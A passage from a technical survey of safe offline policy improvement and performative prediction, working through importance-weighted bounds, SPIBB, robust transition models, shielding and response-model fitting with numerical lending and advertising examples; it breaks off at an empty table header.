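w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / β(a_H | s_H)]

This product equals the candidate's probability of producing the whole history divided by the current policy's probability of producing it. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so nobody has to estimate them. Multiplying each return by its history's weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, as long as there is overlap at every step.

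The drawback is variance. Suppose the current policy chooses between two ads by tossing a fair coin, and the candidate always shows the same ad in a given state. Each decision that matches the candidate's choice doubles the history's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. After H decisions, only 1 history in 2^H has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 2^H. The table assumes that half of all users would have a return of 1 under the candidate and the other half a return of 0.

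| Decisions per history | Histories that match the candidate | Histories needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 205,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 210 million |

If the site ran the candidate, 100 users would give the same precision at any of these lengths. With ten decisions per history, a file of 1,000 histories has a 38% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero.

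The variance grows much more slowly for a candidate that differs little from the current policy. If the candidate shows its preferred ad 60% of the time instead of 50%, the average squared weight after ten decisions is about 1.5, compared with 1,024 for the candidate that always shows the same ad. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, note that a safety test based on these weights therefore favours candidates that resemble the current policy. They suggest running several different approved policies at once, so that the next records cover a wider range of candidates more evenly.

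Weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it also helps. In the coin example, a click on the first ad then gets a weight of at most 2, whatever happens later. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, use this weighting in most of their applications at Adobe because it has lower variance and is still unbiased. The weighting makes no difference when the only outcome that matters comes at the end, such as a borrower's debt after ten years of decisions. Doubly robust estimates can reduce the variance further, but they require a fitted response model.

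### A lower bound despite enormous weights

Large weights also make the standard confidence bounds too loose to be useful. Thomas and colleagues showed this on mountain car, a common test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. They had 100,000 histories of up to 20 steps, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the maximum possible was 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on that maximum, so it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on an expected return that cannot be negative.

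Their solution is to cap the weighted returns, replacing every value above the cap with the cap itself. This cannot raise the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. The cap must be low enough to keep the margin small without discarding too much of the average, so the algorithm uses a twentieth of the histories to choose it and computes the bound from the rest. In the mountain car test, the best cap was around 100 and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

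The cap lowers the estimate, so a lower bound on a benefit remains valid, but capping a harm would make a candidate look safer than it is. Missing overlap also makes the estimate too low, which is dangerous when estimating a harm, as in THEIA. Thomas and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds for a non-negative benefit. A lender whose measure of harm runs from 0 to 1 could avoid both problems by putting a lower bound on 1 minus the harm.

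When a sample misses the rare large values, Student's t lower bound is overcautious, whereas the upper bound can be unsafe, as in the lottery example. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports a simulation with a skewed distribution in which a 95% lower bound from the t formula failed less than 5% of the time in small samples, with the failure rate approaching 5% as the samples grew. The capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials at any sample size, so it was safe but looser than necessary.

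### Replacing an advertising policy

Thomas and colleagues also tested the capped bound on an advertising problem. They built a simulator of users from data on a Fortune 50 company's website, so the test relied on a fitted response model even though the method did not. Each user was described by 31 numbers, and at each of 20 steps the policy chose between two classes of ad. Under the current policy, users clicked an average of 0.0765 times over the 20 steps. A new policy from Adobe's own learning algorithm had a true average of 0.086, which is 12% higher.

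With 2 million histories from the current policy, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the current average. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the switch. With 5 million histories, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for another million histories, after which the bound was about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint). The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect this much data, but a hospital or a small bank could not.

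Their second paper adds a search for candidates and a held-out test, as in THEIA. It uses a fifth of the histories for the search and the rest for the test. If the lower bound on the candidate's return is below the required level, the algorithm keeps the old policy. To avoid candidates that look good only in the search data, the algorithm can also restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If each has half the weight, an action with a probability of 40% under the old policy has a probability between 20% and 70% under the mixture.

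In a second advertising simulation, built from another company's data, the algorithm approved better policies within about 3,000 histories even with the strict capped bound. The earlier test needed 2 million, probably in part because it evaluated a policy from a separate algorithm, whereas this algorithm searches for candidates predicted to pass. No approved policy was worse than the required level, but there were only ten trials, too few to check whether the error rate stays within the permitted 5%. In the mountain car problem, which had 100 trials, the error rate stayed below 0.6%.

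As with repeated runs of THEIA, the permitted error probabilities add up when a site keeps replacing its policy. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one bad replacement in k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The version of the algorithm used in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds, so its strict guarantee held only until the first change of policy.

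### Learning from single steps

A transition model makes far better use of long histories. Suppose the coin-tossing site has records of 1,000 users with ten visits each. On average, only about one of those users saw exactly the ads that the candidate would have shown. But if a user is always in one of five states, there are only ten combinations of state and ad, so the 10,000 visits contain about 1,000 examples of each if they are spread evenly. The fitted transition probability is the number of times that ad a in state s led to state s′ divided by the number of times the site showed ad a in state s. A computer can then work out the return of any policy by chaining these probabilities, which in effect joins one user's first visit to another user's second.

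Finding the best policy in the fitted model and deploying it can go badly wrong. If an action appears only twice in the records and happened to lead to a good result both times, the fitted model assigns that result probability 1, so optimisation favours policies that take the action. Another 100,000 records don't help if the current policy hardly ever takes that action.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore work with a set of plausible models. For each state and action, the true probabilities may differ from the fitted ones by at most

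e(s, a) = √((2 / n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ))

where n is the number of records for that state and action, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The difference is the sum of the gaps across all possible next states, so it cannot exceed 2. With these margins, the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 5%, 1,000 records give a margin of 0.22, which allows about 11 percentage points of probability to move from some next states to others. With 12 records or fewer, the margin is above 2 and the data rule out nothing.

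### Comparing two policies in the same world

A cautious test that compares the candidate's worst return across the plausible models with the current policy's best can reject a candidate that is certainly better. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the two policies differ only in a well-understood state, where the candidate earns 1 more. Both then reach a poorly understood state, take the same action there and receive either +10 or −10. The candidate's return is therefore 11 or −9, and the current policy's is 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the candidate, although those two returns come from different models and the candidate earns 1 more under each model.

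Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies within each plausible model M and choose the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage:

maximise over π: the minimum over M of [return(π, M) − return(current policy, M)]

The current policy has zero advantage over itself, so the best achievable value is never negative. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy cannot do worse than the current one.

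The best choice may be to randomize. Suppose there are two plausible models. One action improves on the current policy by 1 if the first model is true and by 0 if the second is, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 whichever model is true.

The optimisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Petrik and colleagues suggest a shortcut that treats the fitted probabilities as exact for the current policy's actions. They consider this reasonable because that policy usually generated the data. In a simulation of customers using an online system, the shortcut reliably produced better policies than the current one, even with few records. The policy that was best in the fitted model was sometimes much worse than the current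 one.

They also simulated a trader who stores electricity in a battery and sells it when prices rise. The battery's physics is well understood, so the trader had to estimate only how prices move between 10 levels, rather than the outcome of each of 1,000 state-action combinations. The shortcut performed best in most cases, although the results are averages over only five runs.

The shortcut suits a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if the current policy sometimes takes every action, the shortcut treats the whole fitted model as exact. This is awkward because policies that try every action produce the most informative records.

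### Copying the old policy where records are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method, SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping). It counts the records for each combination of state and action. If a combination has fewer than a threshold of N records, the new policy keeps the current policy's probability for that action in that state. In each state, the new policy gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return in the fitted model among those with at least N records.

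For example, suppose that in some state the current policy shows ad A 60% of the time, ad B 39% and ad C 1%. In 1,000 visits, C appears about ten times. If the threshold is 20, C keeps its 1% and the better of A and B gets the other 99%. The new policy cannot show C more often, even if all ten users who saw it clicked. A relaxed version of SPIBB may show C less often than before, but not more often. It can therefore drop actions that look bad on little data, but the safety proof does not cover this version.

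The theorem for the strict version bounds how much worse the new policy can be than the current one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

[4V / (1 − γ)] × √((2 / N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)) − predicted gain

where V is the largest possible size of a return, and the predicted gain is the improvement according to the fitted model. (The theorem as printed has the logarithm outside the square root, but the derivation puts it inside.) Unlike THEIA's guarantee, this one permits some deterioration, and a designer has to decide how much is acceptable.

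When the logarithm is expanded, the number of actions enters only through its own logarithm, but the term 2^S adds 0.69 for each state. In a large problem, the number of records needed for each combination of state and action therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, and adding states also creates more combinations to cover.

A longer horizon increases the number of records needed far less for an estimated transition model than for importance weights, where that number can double with every step. Researchers often treat 1 / (1 − γ) as the planning horizon, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95. If V stays fixed, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to this horizon, so the required number of records grows with its square. If every step can bring a new reward, V grows as well, and the required number of records grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

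### What the experiments used instead of the theorem

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent must travel from one corner to the opposite one but moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The current policy had an average return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data and looked at both the average and the worst 1% of runs.

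The best policy in the fitted model beat the current policy on average, but it was catastrophic fairly often, sometimes even with very large datasets. A robust method that maximised the worst-case return learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the records were densest, instead of going to the goal. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the current policy even in its worst runs, and the strict version did slightly worse. The reweighting method of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but further from the best possible return.

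SPIBB was most useful when the current policy was already good. In randomly generated problems with 50 states where the current policy was close to optimal, only the two SPIBB versions had small losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the current policy was poor, the best policy in the fitted model was both safer and better, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets.

The theorem does not guarantee these results. With 25 states, 4 actions, returns between 0 and 1, and δ = 5%, a threshold of 20 allows a loss of up to about 128 before subtracting the predicted gain, but no loss can exceed 1. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 would take about 33 million records for every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of 10 and 20 in their main comparisons because these worked. The reweighting method did best with δ = 0.9, which is also outside the range where its guarantee is useful.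 The comparison is good evidence of how the algorithms behave on small problems, but not of how useful either guarantee is.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that, in practice, a softer version of the rule further improved both safety and average performance at a threshold of 10.

Laroche and colleagues also describe a "model-free" version of SPIBB. The term could mislead a reader comparing the two families, because in reinforcement learning it means that the algorithm estimates the return of each action directly, without first estimating transition probabilities. They prove that, with a finite number of states, this version gives the same estimated returns as the one with an explicit model. It therefore relies on the same assumption about states and belongs with the model-based methods when judging its guarantee. Its advantage is that it works with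 neural networks. On a simulated helicopter task, ordinary deep reinforcement learning produced a policy much worse than the current one, while the SPIBB version improved on the current policy on average, and also in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8.

### Using known structure to need fewer records

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the data needed by telling the algorithm which probabilities are the same. On a frozen lake, for example, the chance of slipping might be identical on every square. Even if that chance is unknown, the algorithm can pool the records from all the squares, so every square passes the threshold sooner.

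They also use an improvement from earlier work that replaces 2^S in the logarithm with S^2, where S is the number of states. For 500 states and 4 actions, this reduces the required threshold by a factor of about 18 for the same permitted loss.

They ran each experiment with 1,024 random seeds, mostly at a threshold of 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on the grid problem and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Another technique compares the best that can follow an action with the worst that can follow the alternatives, and removes actions that no optimal policy would take, whatever the unknown probabilities are. It reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude on some problems and had no effect on others. A more exact version was impractical because one solver took six hours to find that it could not remove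 a single action, and another had not finished after twelve.

In the worst runs, pooling sometimes lost more than standard SPIBB did, because an unlucky sample that would have distorted the estimate for one square distorts the estimates for all of them with pooling. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this problem in rock-paper-scissors.

Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within the theorem's limits, but the limits were very loose. The permitted loss was about 2,895 in a taxi-driving problem. In rock-paper-scissors it was about 41 at the lower threshold and 19 at the higher one. If a win scores 1 and a defeat scores −1, the average returns of any two policies over 20 rounds can differ by at most 40, so the limit of 41 doesn't rule out any possible loss.

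The proof also assumes that the shared structure holds. If some squares are more slippery than others, pooling produces an average that is wrong for most of them. Collecting more records makes that average more precise but does not correct the error.

### Shields against unsafe states

SPIBB falls back on the current policy where there are few records, so it assumes that the current policy is acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds protection for cases where it is not. The designer lists unsafe states to avoid and target states to reach, and specifies which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses the records to estimate an interval for each transition probability. In the paper's experiments, all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 90%. For each action, the algorithm then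 calculates the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks any action for which this probability is too low. It applies to the current policy as well as the new one.

They compared the methods with and without shields on four problems, with 1,000 runs each. The shielded versions generally did better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and performed similarly with large ones. The difference was greatest in the largest problem, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. There, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average run without a shield at every dataset size. On an 8 × 8 frozen lake, shielded policies trained on little data often failed to reach the goal but almost never fell into a hole.

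With very small datasets, much of the shield's benefit probably comes from what the designer specified rather than from the records. In a problem with 1,000 possible transitions, an interval based on four records or fewer covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The shield can still identify an action that cannot lead to a hole, because it is given the set of possible transitions. The unshielded methods did not have this information.

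The guarantee also covers individual actions, not the total risk of a policy. To keep the calculation manageable, Galesloot and colleagues ignore risks already taken. In three of their four problems, the shield allows actions with up to a 20% chance of failure. Suppose a policy takes ten steps with a 5% risk each, although a riskless alternative is available every time. The shield allows each step, because the safest route afterwards would add no further risk, but the policy as a whole fails about 40% of the time. A designer who wants to limit the total risk would need to choose a much stricter threshold or check the finished policy separately.

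### When the proofs apply

Like reweighting, model-based methods can therefore offer proofs of safe improvement, and their data requirements grow much more slowly with the horizon. Both kinds of proof assume that the world stays the same after the data are collected, but Theocharous and colleagues say that in marketing it often changes because of trends and seasons. The model-based proofs also assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant about the past and that the true transition probabilities are among those the method allows for.

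An advertising example shows what can happen when the state omits relevant information. A site shows each user one ad on each of two visits, and its current policy chooses between A and B with a coin toss. On the first visit, the click rate is 7% for A and 5% for B. On the second visit, the rates are 11% for A and 10% for B if the user saw the other ad first, but 3% and 2% if the ad is a repeat. The current policy gets 12.5 clicks per 100 users.

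If the recorded state contains only the visit number, the fitted model mixes the two groups on the second visit. It estimates a click rate of 7% for A and 6% for B, whatever the user saw before, so it predicts 14 clicks per 100 users for a policy that always shows A. The true number is 10. With enough records, the counts would pass SPIBB's threshold and SPIBB would switch to the worse policy. The theorem would not apply, because its assumption about the state is false. Petrik and colleagues' set of plausible models would shrink around the same wrong rates.

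A quarter of the users saw A twice, so reweighting gives each of their histories a weight of 4, and the estimate is, on average, the correct 10 clicks per 100 users. Thomas and colleagues note that their results also hold when only part of the true state is available to the policy, as long as its choices depend on the current observation.

The site could fix its model by adding the previous ad to the state. But users might also remember the ad before that, or the one they saw ten visits ago. To be sure of leaving nothing out, the state would have to include every ad the user has seen, and by the twentieth visit there would be 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, possible sequences of earlier ads. The model would then need as much data as reweighting does. A model needs less data than reweighting over long horizons because it assumes that most of the past no longer matters.

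## Predictors that shift a whole population: trial deployments and fitted response models

Reweighted histories and estimated transition models both treat each user as a separate source of evidence, but some effects of a predictor depend on how the whole population responds. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the same side road, the road fills up and the predicted travel time is wrong for all of them. If applicants learn which features raise a bank's new credit score, they may change their finances before applying and so differ from the applicants on file. In such cases, using a predictor on a whole population provides only one observation of how that population responds, however many people it contains.

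Research on this problem is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy, because a published forecast changes what people do.

### The distribution map and performative risk

The distribution map, D, describes how the population responds. For each predictor θ, D(θ) is the distribution of the data that people generate once θ is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on those data:

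PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a record, usually a person's features and label, and ℓ is a loss such as the squared prediction error. The predictor appears twice in the formula because it makes the predictions and also changes the data used to test them.

Performative risk is an average over the population that results from deploying a predictor, whereas a repercussion concerns one person who received a particular prediction. Performative risk also usually measures how wrong the predictions are, or what the errors cost the institution, rather than how people fare.

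Records of individuals are still enough in the special case of outcome performativity, where people's features stay the same and each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction. Records of randomised predictions then show how people respond, as they do for THEIA. Outside this case, the records of one logged predictor show the distribution map at only one point, and reweighting them cannot recover the rest.

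Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, give an example small enough to work through. A predictor outputs one number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². They present it as a biased coin, but it could also describe a lender that gives all its borrowers the same predicted default risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, point out that a high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. With μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, half of the borrowers default if the lender predicts 0, and 80% default if it predicts 1. For the squared error, the performative risk is

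PR(θ) = 0.5 − 0.8θ + 0.7θ² − 0.2θ³

A lender that ignored this feedback would retrain by setting θ to the latest default rate. Starting from θ = 0.5, it would see a default rate of 62.5%, then about 66%, and would eventually settle at θ = 0.683, where the prediction matches the default rate it causes. Such a predictor is called performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the predictor. But a stable predictor need not have the lowest performative risk. In the example, the stable predictor has a risk of 0.216, while the performative optimum, θ = 1, has a risk of 0.2.

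### Learning from trial deployments

A lender that did not know μ and η would have to try other values of θ to find the optimum. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's result, so it has to balance trying new options against using those that already look good. The paper's algorithm uses no response model, but the user must supply an upper limit on how strongly the population can respond. In the example, the default rate changes by at most 0.4 for each unit of θ.

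The lender can also use each trial to learn about predictors it has not tried, by computing their errors on the same borrowers. Suppose it uses θ = 0.5 and sees a default rate of 62.5%. Its average squared error is 0.25, while a prediction of 0 would have had an error of 0.625 on these borrowers. Switching to 0 would change the default rate, and therefore the error, by at most 0.2. The performative risk of predicting 0 is then at least 0.425, which is more than 0.25, so the lender can rule out predicting 0 without trying it.

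The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.35. It does not rule out θ = 1, whose risk could be anywhere from 0.175 to 0.575. The lender has to use that prediction on real borrowers to find out. (With a limited number of borrowers, all these ranges also need a margin for sampling error.)

The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues works in rounds, each with a finer grid than the last. In each round, it covers the remaining predictors with a grid, tries the grid points in random order, and discards regions that cannot contain the optimum. It may deploy a grid point that already looks poor if the result will help evaluate a promising neighbour. The researchers evaluate the search by adding up the excess risk of every predictor tried, so a good algorithm wastes few trials. This total includes prediction errors but not the trials' effects on people.

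The number of trials grows quickly with the number of parameters. Covering five parameters at a spacing of 0.1 takes roughly 100,000 predictors, and measuring the risk of each to within about 0.1 takes about 100 outcomes, or 10 million outcomes in total. This total matches the rate that Jagadeesan and colleagues prove. They show that the excess risk after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and can be smaller in favourable problems. Lin and Zrnic quote the rate as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples, which would reduce the total to 1 million. A lender that changed its predictor every week would need about 1,900 years to try all 100,000, although discarding regions early would save some of these trials.

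A local search needs far fewer predictors at a time. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes an algorithm that changes each parameter of the current predictor slightly, one at a time, to see how the population responds. The algorithm then proposes a larger change, deploys it, and keeps it if the risk falls by about as much as expected. Otherwise, it returns to the previous predictor and tries a smaller step. For a predictor with five parameters, each iteration needs data from seven deployments: the current predictor, five slightly altered ones and the proposal. The search provably reaches a point where small changes no longer help, but a better predictor may exist elsewhere. Du and colleagues warn that trial deployments can affect people even if the algorithm then rejects the step.

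Real trials would also be slow. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that borrowers may take years to adapt to a new predictor, and they know of no solution for a designer who has to learn from real deployments. They also know of no dataset collected by deploying a series of predictors and recording the response, and they say that collecting one could be very expensive or even unethical. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) similarly notes that deploying a new predictor often costs far more than collecting data.

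Long trials also make it less safe to assume that the same predictor always produces the same data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies populations that also change for reasons unrelated to the predictor. A lender that tried one predictor before a recession and another during it could mistake the recession's effect for the predictor's.

### Loosening a threshold in safe steps

Bandit methods may try a very bad predictor before they learn that it is bad. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from a safe setting and loosening it gradually. The method keeps the predictor fixed and adjusts one threshold, λ. In the paper's credit example, software approves applicants whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. The highest setting, λ = 1, is safe because the software then approves almost nobody.

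At each step, the lender collects records under the current threshold, λ_old, and moves to the lowest λ that satisfies

average loss at λ + sampling margin + τ × (λ_old − λ) ≤ α

The average loss comes from the records, α is the limit on the risk, and τ allows for how applicants respond to the new threshold. Suppose α is 0.3, the margin is 0.035 and τ is 1.5. If 3% of the applicants on record later became delinquent and would have been approved at λ = 0.85, the left side is 0.03 + 0.035 + 0.225 = 0.29, and the lender can lower the threshold from 1 to 0.85. Most of that total is the 0.225 that allows for the unknown response. The lender then collects new records at 0.85 and measures the next change in threshold from there. The process stops when the steps become very small.

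With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the method uses keeps the true risk at or below α. If the method has enough records to start loosening the threshold, the final threshold also comes within a chosen distance of the limit, so the method cannot satisfy the guarantee just by staying at the safe setting. Unlike a bound on the excess risk of the final predictor, this guarantee also protects against high-risk trial deployments.

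The proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, and a threshold at which the loss is zero. It also requires τ to be at least as large as the population's true sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the losses can shift as λ changes. The method does not need a description of how people respond, but the user does not know the true sensitivity and has to choose τ from knowledge of the problem. If τ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is large, the method takes many small steps, each of which needs new records.

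Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with a simulated response. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get automatic approval, without becoming any more likely to repay. Each step used 2,000 records, with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. The researchers estimated the sensitivity at no more than 1.38, and the method kept the risk within the limit, as guaranteed, when τ was at least that large. Some smaller values, such as 0.5, also worked. The researchers could measure the sensitivity only because they had written the response rule themselves, whereas a bank would have to guess it.

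The limit was also loose. It allowed future delinquents approved by the software to make up 30% of all applicants. Half of the people in the data were delinquent, so the software could approve up to 60% of the delinquents. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues instead limited the average of the worst 10% of losses. This took 10,000 records per step, because about 94% of applicants caused no loss and so provided little information about the worst cases.

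To use the method, a bank would need to know whether applicants just above the cutoff became delinquent, including those the human reviewers refused. Limiting harm to applicants instead of the bank's own losses would be harder, because the bank's records don't show how an applicant's debts would have developed after the opposite decision. There may also be no threshold with zero harm, since refusing a loan can hurt an applicant too.

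### Fitting a response model to the trials

Lin and Zrnic use trials to fit a response model, and then choose a predictor with its help. Their method, plug-in performative optimisation, has three steps:

1. Deploy a varied set of randomly chosen predictors and record the data that each one produces.
2. Choose a family of response models and fit its parameters, β, to those data.
3. Compute which predictor has the lowest performative risk according to the fitted response model.

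The third step takes only computing time, but the first still exposes people to arbitrary predictors. A response model therefore reduces the number of trial deployments but does not eliminate them.

In the lending example, suppose the lender assumes that the default rate rises in a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, when it really follows a slight curve. It tries values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits β by least squares. As the data grow, β approaches μ + 0.75η = 0.275. The response model then recommends

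θ = (1 − β) / (2 − 4β) = 0.806

The recommendation of 0.806 is almost 0.2 below the true optimum of 1, but the performative risk is nearly flat in this region. The risk is about 0.205 at the recommendation and 0.200 at the optimum, an excess of about 0.005. With 1,000 observations, the fitted slope would typically be off by about 0.025, and an error of that size in either direction would put the excess risk between 0.002 and 0.009.

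Lin and Zrnic prove a general bound:

PR(plug-in choice) − PR(optimum) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all predictors, between the true performative risk and the risk predicted by the response model when it is fitted to unlimited data. The statistical error is the largest additional gap from fitting the model to only n observations. The factor of 2 appears because the model can both underestimate the risk of the predictor chosen using it and overestimate the risk of the true optimum.

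In the example, the misspecification error is 0.025, because at θ = 1 the straight line predicts a default rate of 77.5% instead of 80%. With unlimited data, the bound is therefore 0.05, ten times the actual excess. The bound can be even looser when some people behave in ways the response model does not describe. If 10% of people do, and losses lie between 0 and 1, a version of the bound allows an excess of up to 0.4.

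A lender could not compute this bound from its records, because the misspecification error depends on the true response. The theorem explains when a wrong response model will still do well, but unlike a high-confidence guarantee, it cannot certify a particular predictor. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the plug-in choice and the true optimum in terms of misspecification, so its result has the same problem.

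### When a wrong response model beats none

The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however complicated the performative risk is. The table shows how many samples it takes to reach an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and misspecification.

| Parameters (d) | Fitted response model, n^(−1/2) | Bandit method, n^(−1/(d+1)) | Bandit method, n^(−1/(d+2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
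| 5 | 100 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 100 | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

If the response model is wrong, the bandit method eventually becomes more accurate than the plug-in method, because its error keeps shrinking while the plug-in error levels off. But that may take an impractical number of samples. In the example, the plug-in bound never falls below 0.05. At the slower of the two bandit rates, reaching 0.05 takes about 8,000 samples with one parameter and more than a billion with five. Even a rough response model may therefore be the better choice for a predictor with more than a few parameters.

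Lin and Zrnic found this pattern in two simulations. In the first, the true response had a curved component of adjustable size, and they fitted a straight-line response model to predictors with 5 or 10 parameters. The excess risk fell equally quickly with and without the curve, but with the curve it levelled off above zero instead of approaching zero. The result was similar in the second simulation, where people changed their features to get a better score and the response model was wrong about how hard those changes were to make. A search that used no response model improved slowly in both simulations, and repeated retraining settled on a predictor worse than the optimum. They did not run the bandit algorithm, so the large gap in the table is a comparison of theoretical rates.

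Other researchers have found cases where misspecification matters more. In *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (July 2026) compared several methods on synthetic problems, with ten trials each. The plug-in method was the fastest when the response was linear. In another problem, it stalled after some progress because its response model had the wrong form. Their own method came close to the optimum by re-estimating the response around each new predictor. The comparison put the plug-in method at some disadvantage, since it used the same linear response model for every problem. Lin and Zrnic suggest more flexible response models, such as neural networks, when a designer knows little about the response and has plenty of data.

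Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using credit records and census data on income, again with simulated responses. When everyone responded in the same linear way, the best methods that relied on a response model beat Du and colleagues' local search on the same number of samples. They then split the population into two groups that responded in opposite directions. A response model with a single slope can describe only the average of the two groups. The methods that relied on such a model stagnated or got worse, while the local search kept improving. These included the method of Hamaguchi and colleagues, which had done best in their own tests four months earlier. Du and colleagues did not test the plug-in method.

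Because the researchers wrote the response rules in all these experiments, the results show how each method performs under a particular kind of error, but not how common such errors are with real borrowers. A designer could check for these errors by holding out some of the trial deployments and testing whether the response model predicts their results. This check would be most useful if the held-out trials included predictors close to the one the model recommends.

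### Why low risk does not mean low harm

A method can minimise performative risk and still leave people worse off, as in the lending example, where a default is bad for the borrower.

| Lender's approach | Prediction θ | Default rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict that nobody defaults | 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| Retrain repeatedly | 0.683 | 68% | 0.216 |
| Plug-in method | 0.806 | 73% | 0.205 |
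| Performative optimum | 1 | 80% | 0.200 |

The performative risk falls from row to row while the default rate rises. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a predictor can achieve a low risk either by learning to predict the current population better or by steering the population towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The optimum in the example relies on steering, because predicting default for everyone pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the prediction right more often. An excess risk of zero would mean only that the lender had reached this optimum.

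Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that a badly misspecified response model can lead to unfair or otherwise poor decisions, for example because it is too coarse to represent some demographic groups. The harm in the table arises instead because the objective leaves out what happens to borrowers, so it would be greatest for a lender with a perfect response model.

The lender could use its fitted response model to limit defaults directly. If a regulator capped the default rate at 70%, the lender could use the straight line to justify predictions up to 0.727, where the true rate is 69.8%, so it would comply. With a cap of 78%, the lender could choose θ = 1, where the line predicts a rate of 77.5%, but the true rate is 80%, which would break the cap. More trials would not help, because the fitted slope would stay at 0.275.

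One could also use the repercussion as the loss, so that the performative risk is the average harm. In the example, the best prediction is then 0, which gives a default rate of 50%. But a bound on excess risk only compares a predictor with the best one available. If the regulator capped the default rate at 45%, every available prediction would exceed the cap, including 0, which has no excess risk.

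## One loan example computed both ways, and methods that combine them

If an applicant's repercussion depends only on the decision about that applicant, a bank can either reweight its records or fit a response model to them. The following example is invented, so we can check both kinds of estimate against the true values.

Half of the applicants have low savings and half have high savings. The repercussion is whether an applicant is in financial distress a year later. A loan triples the risk of distress for low savers and halves it for high savers.

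| Applicants | Distress with a loan | Distress without a loan | Logged predictor approves | Candidate A approves | Candidate B approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
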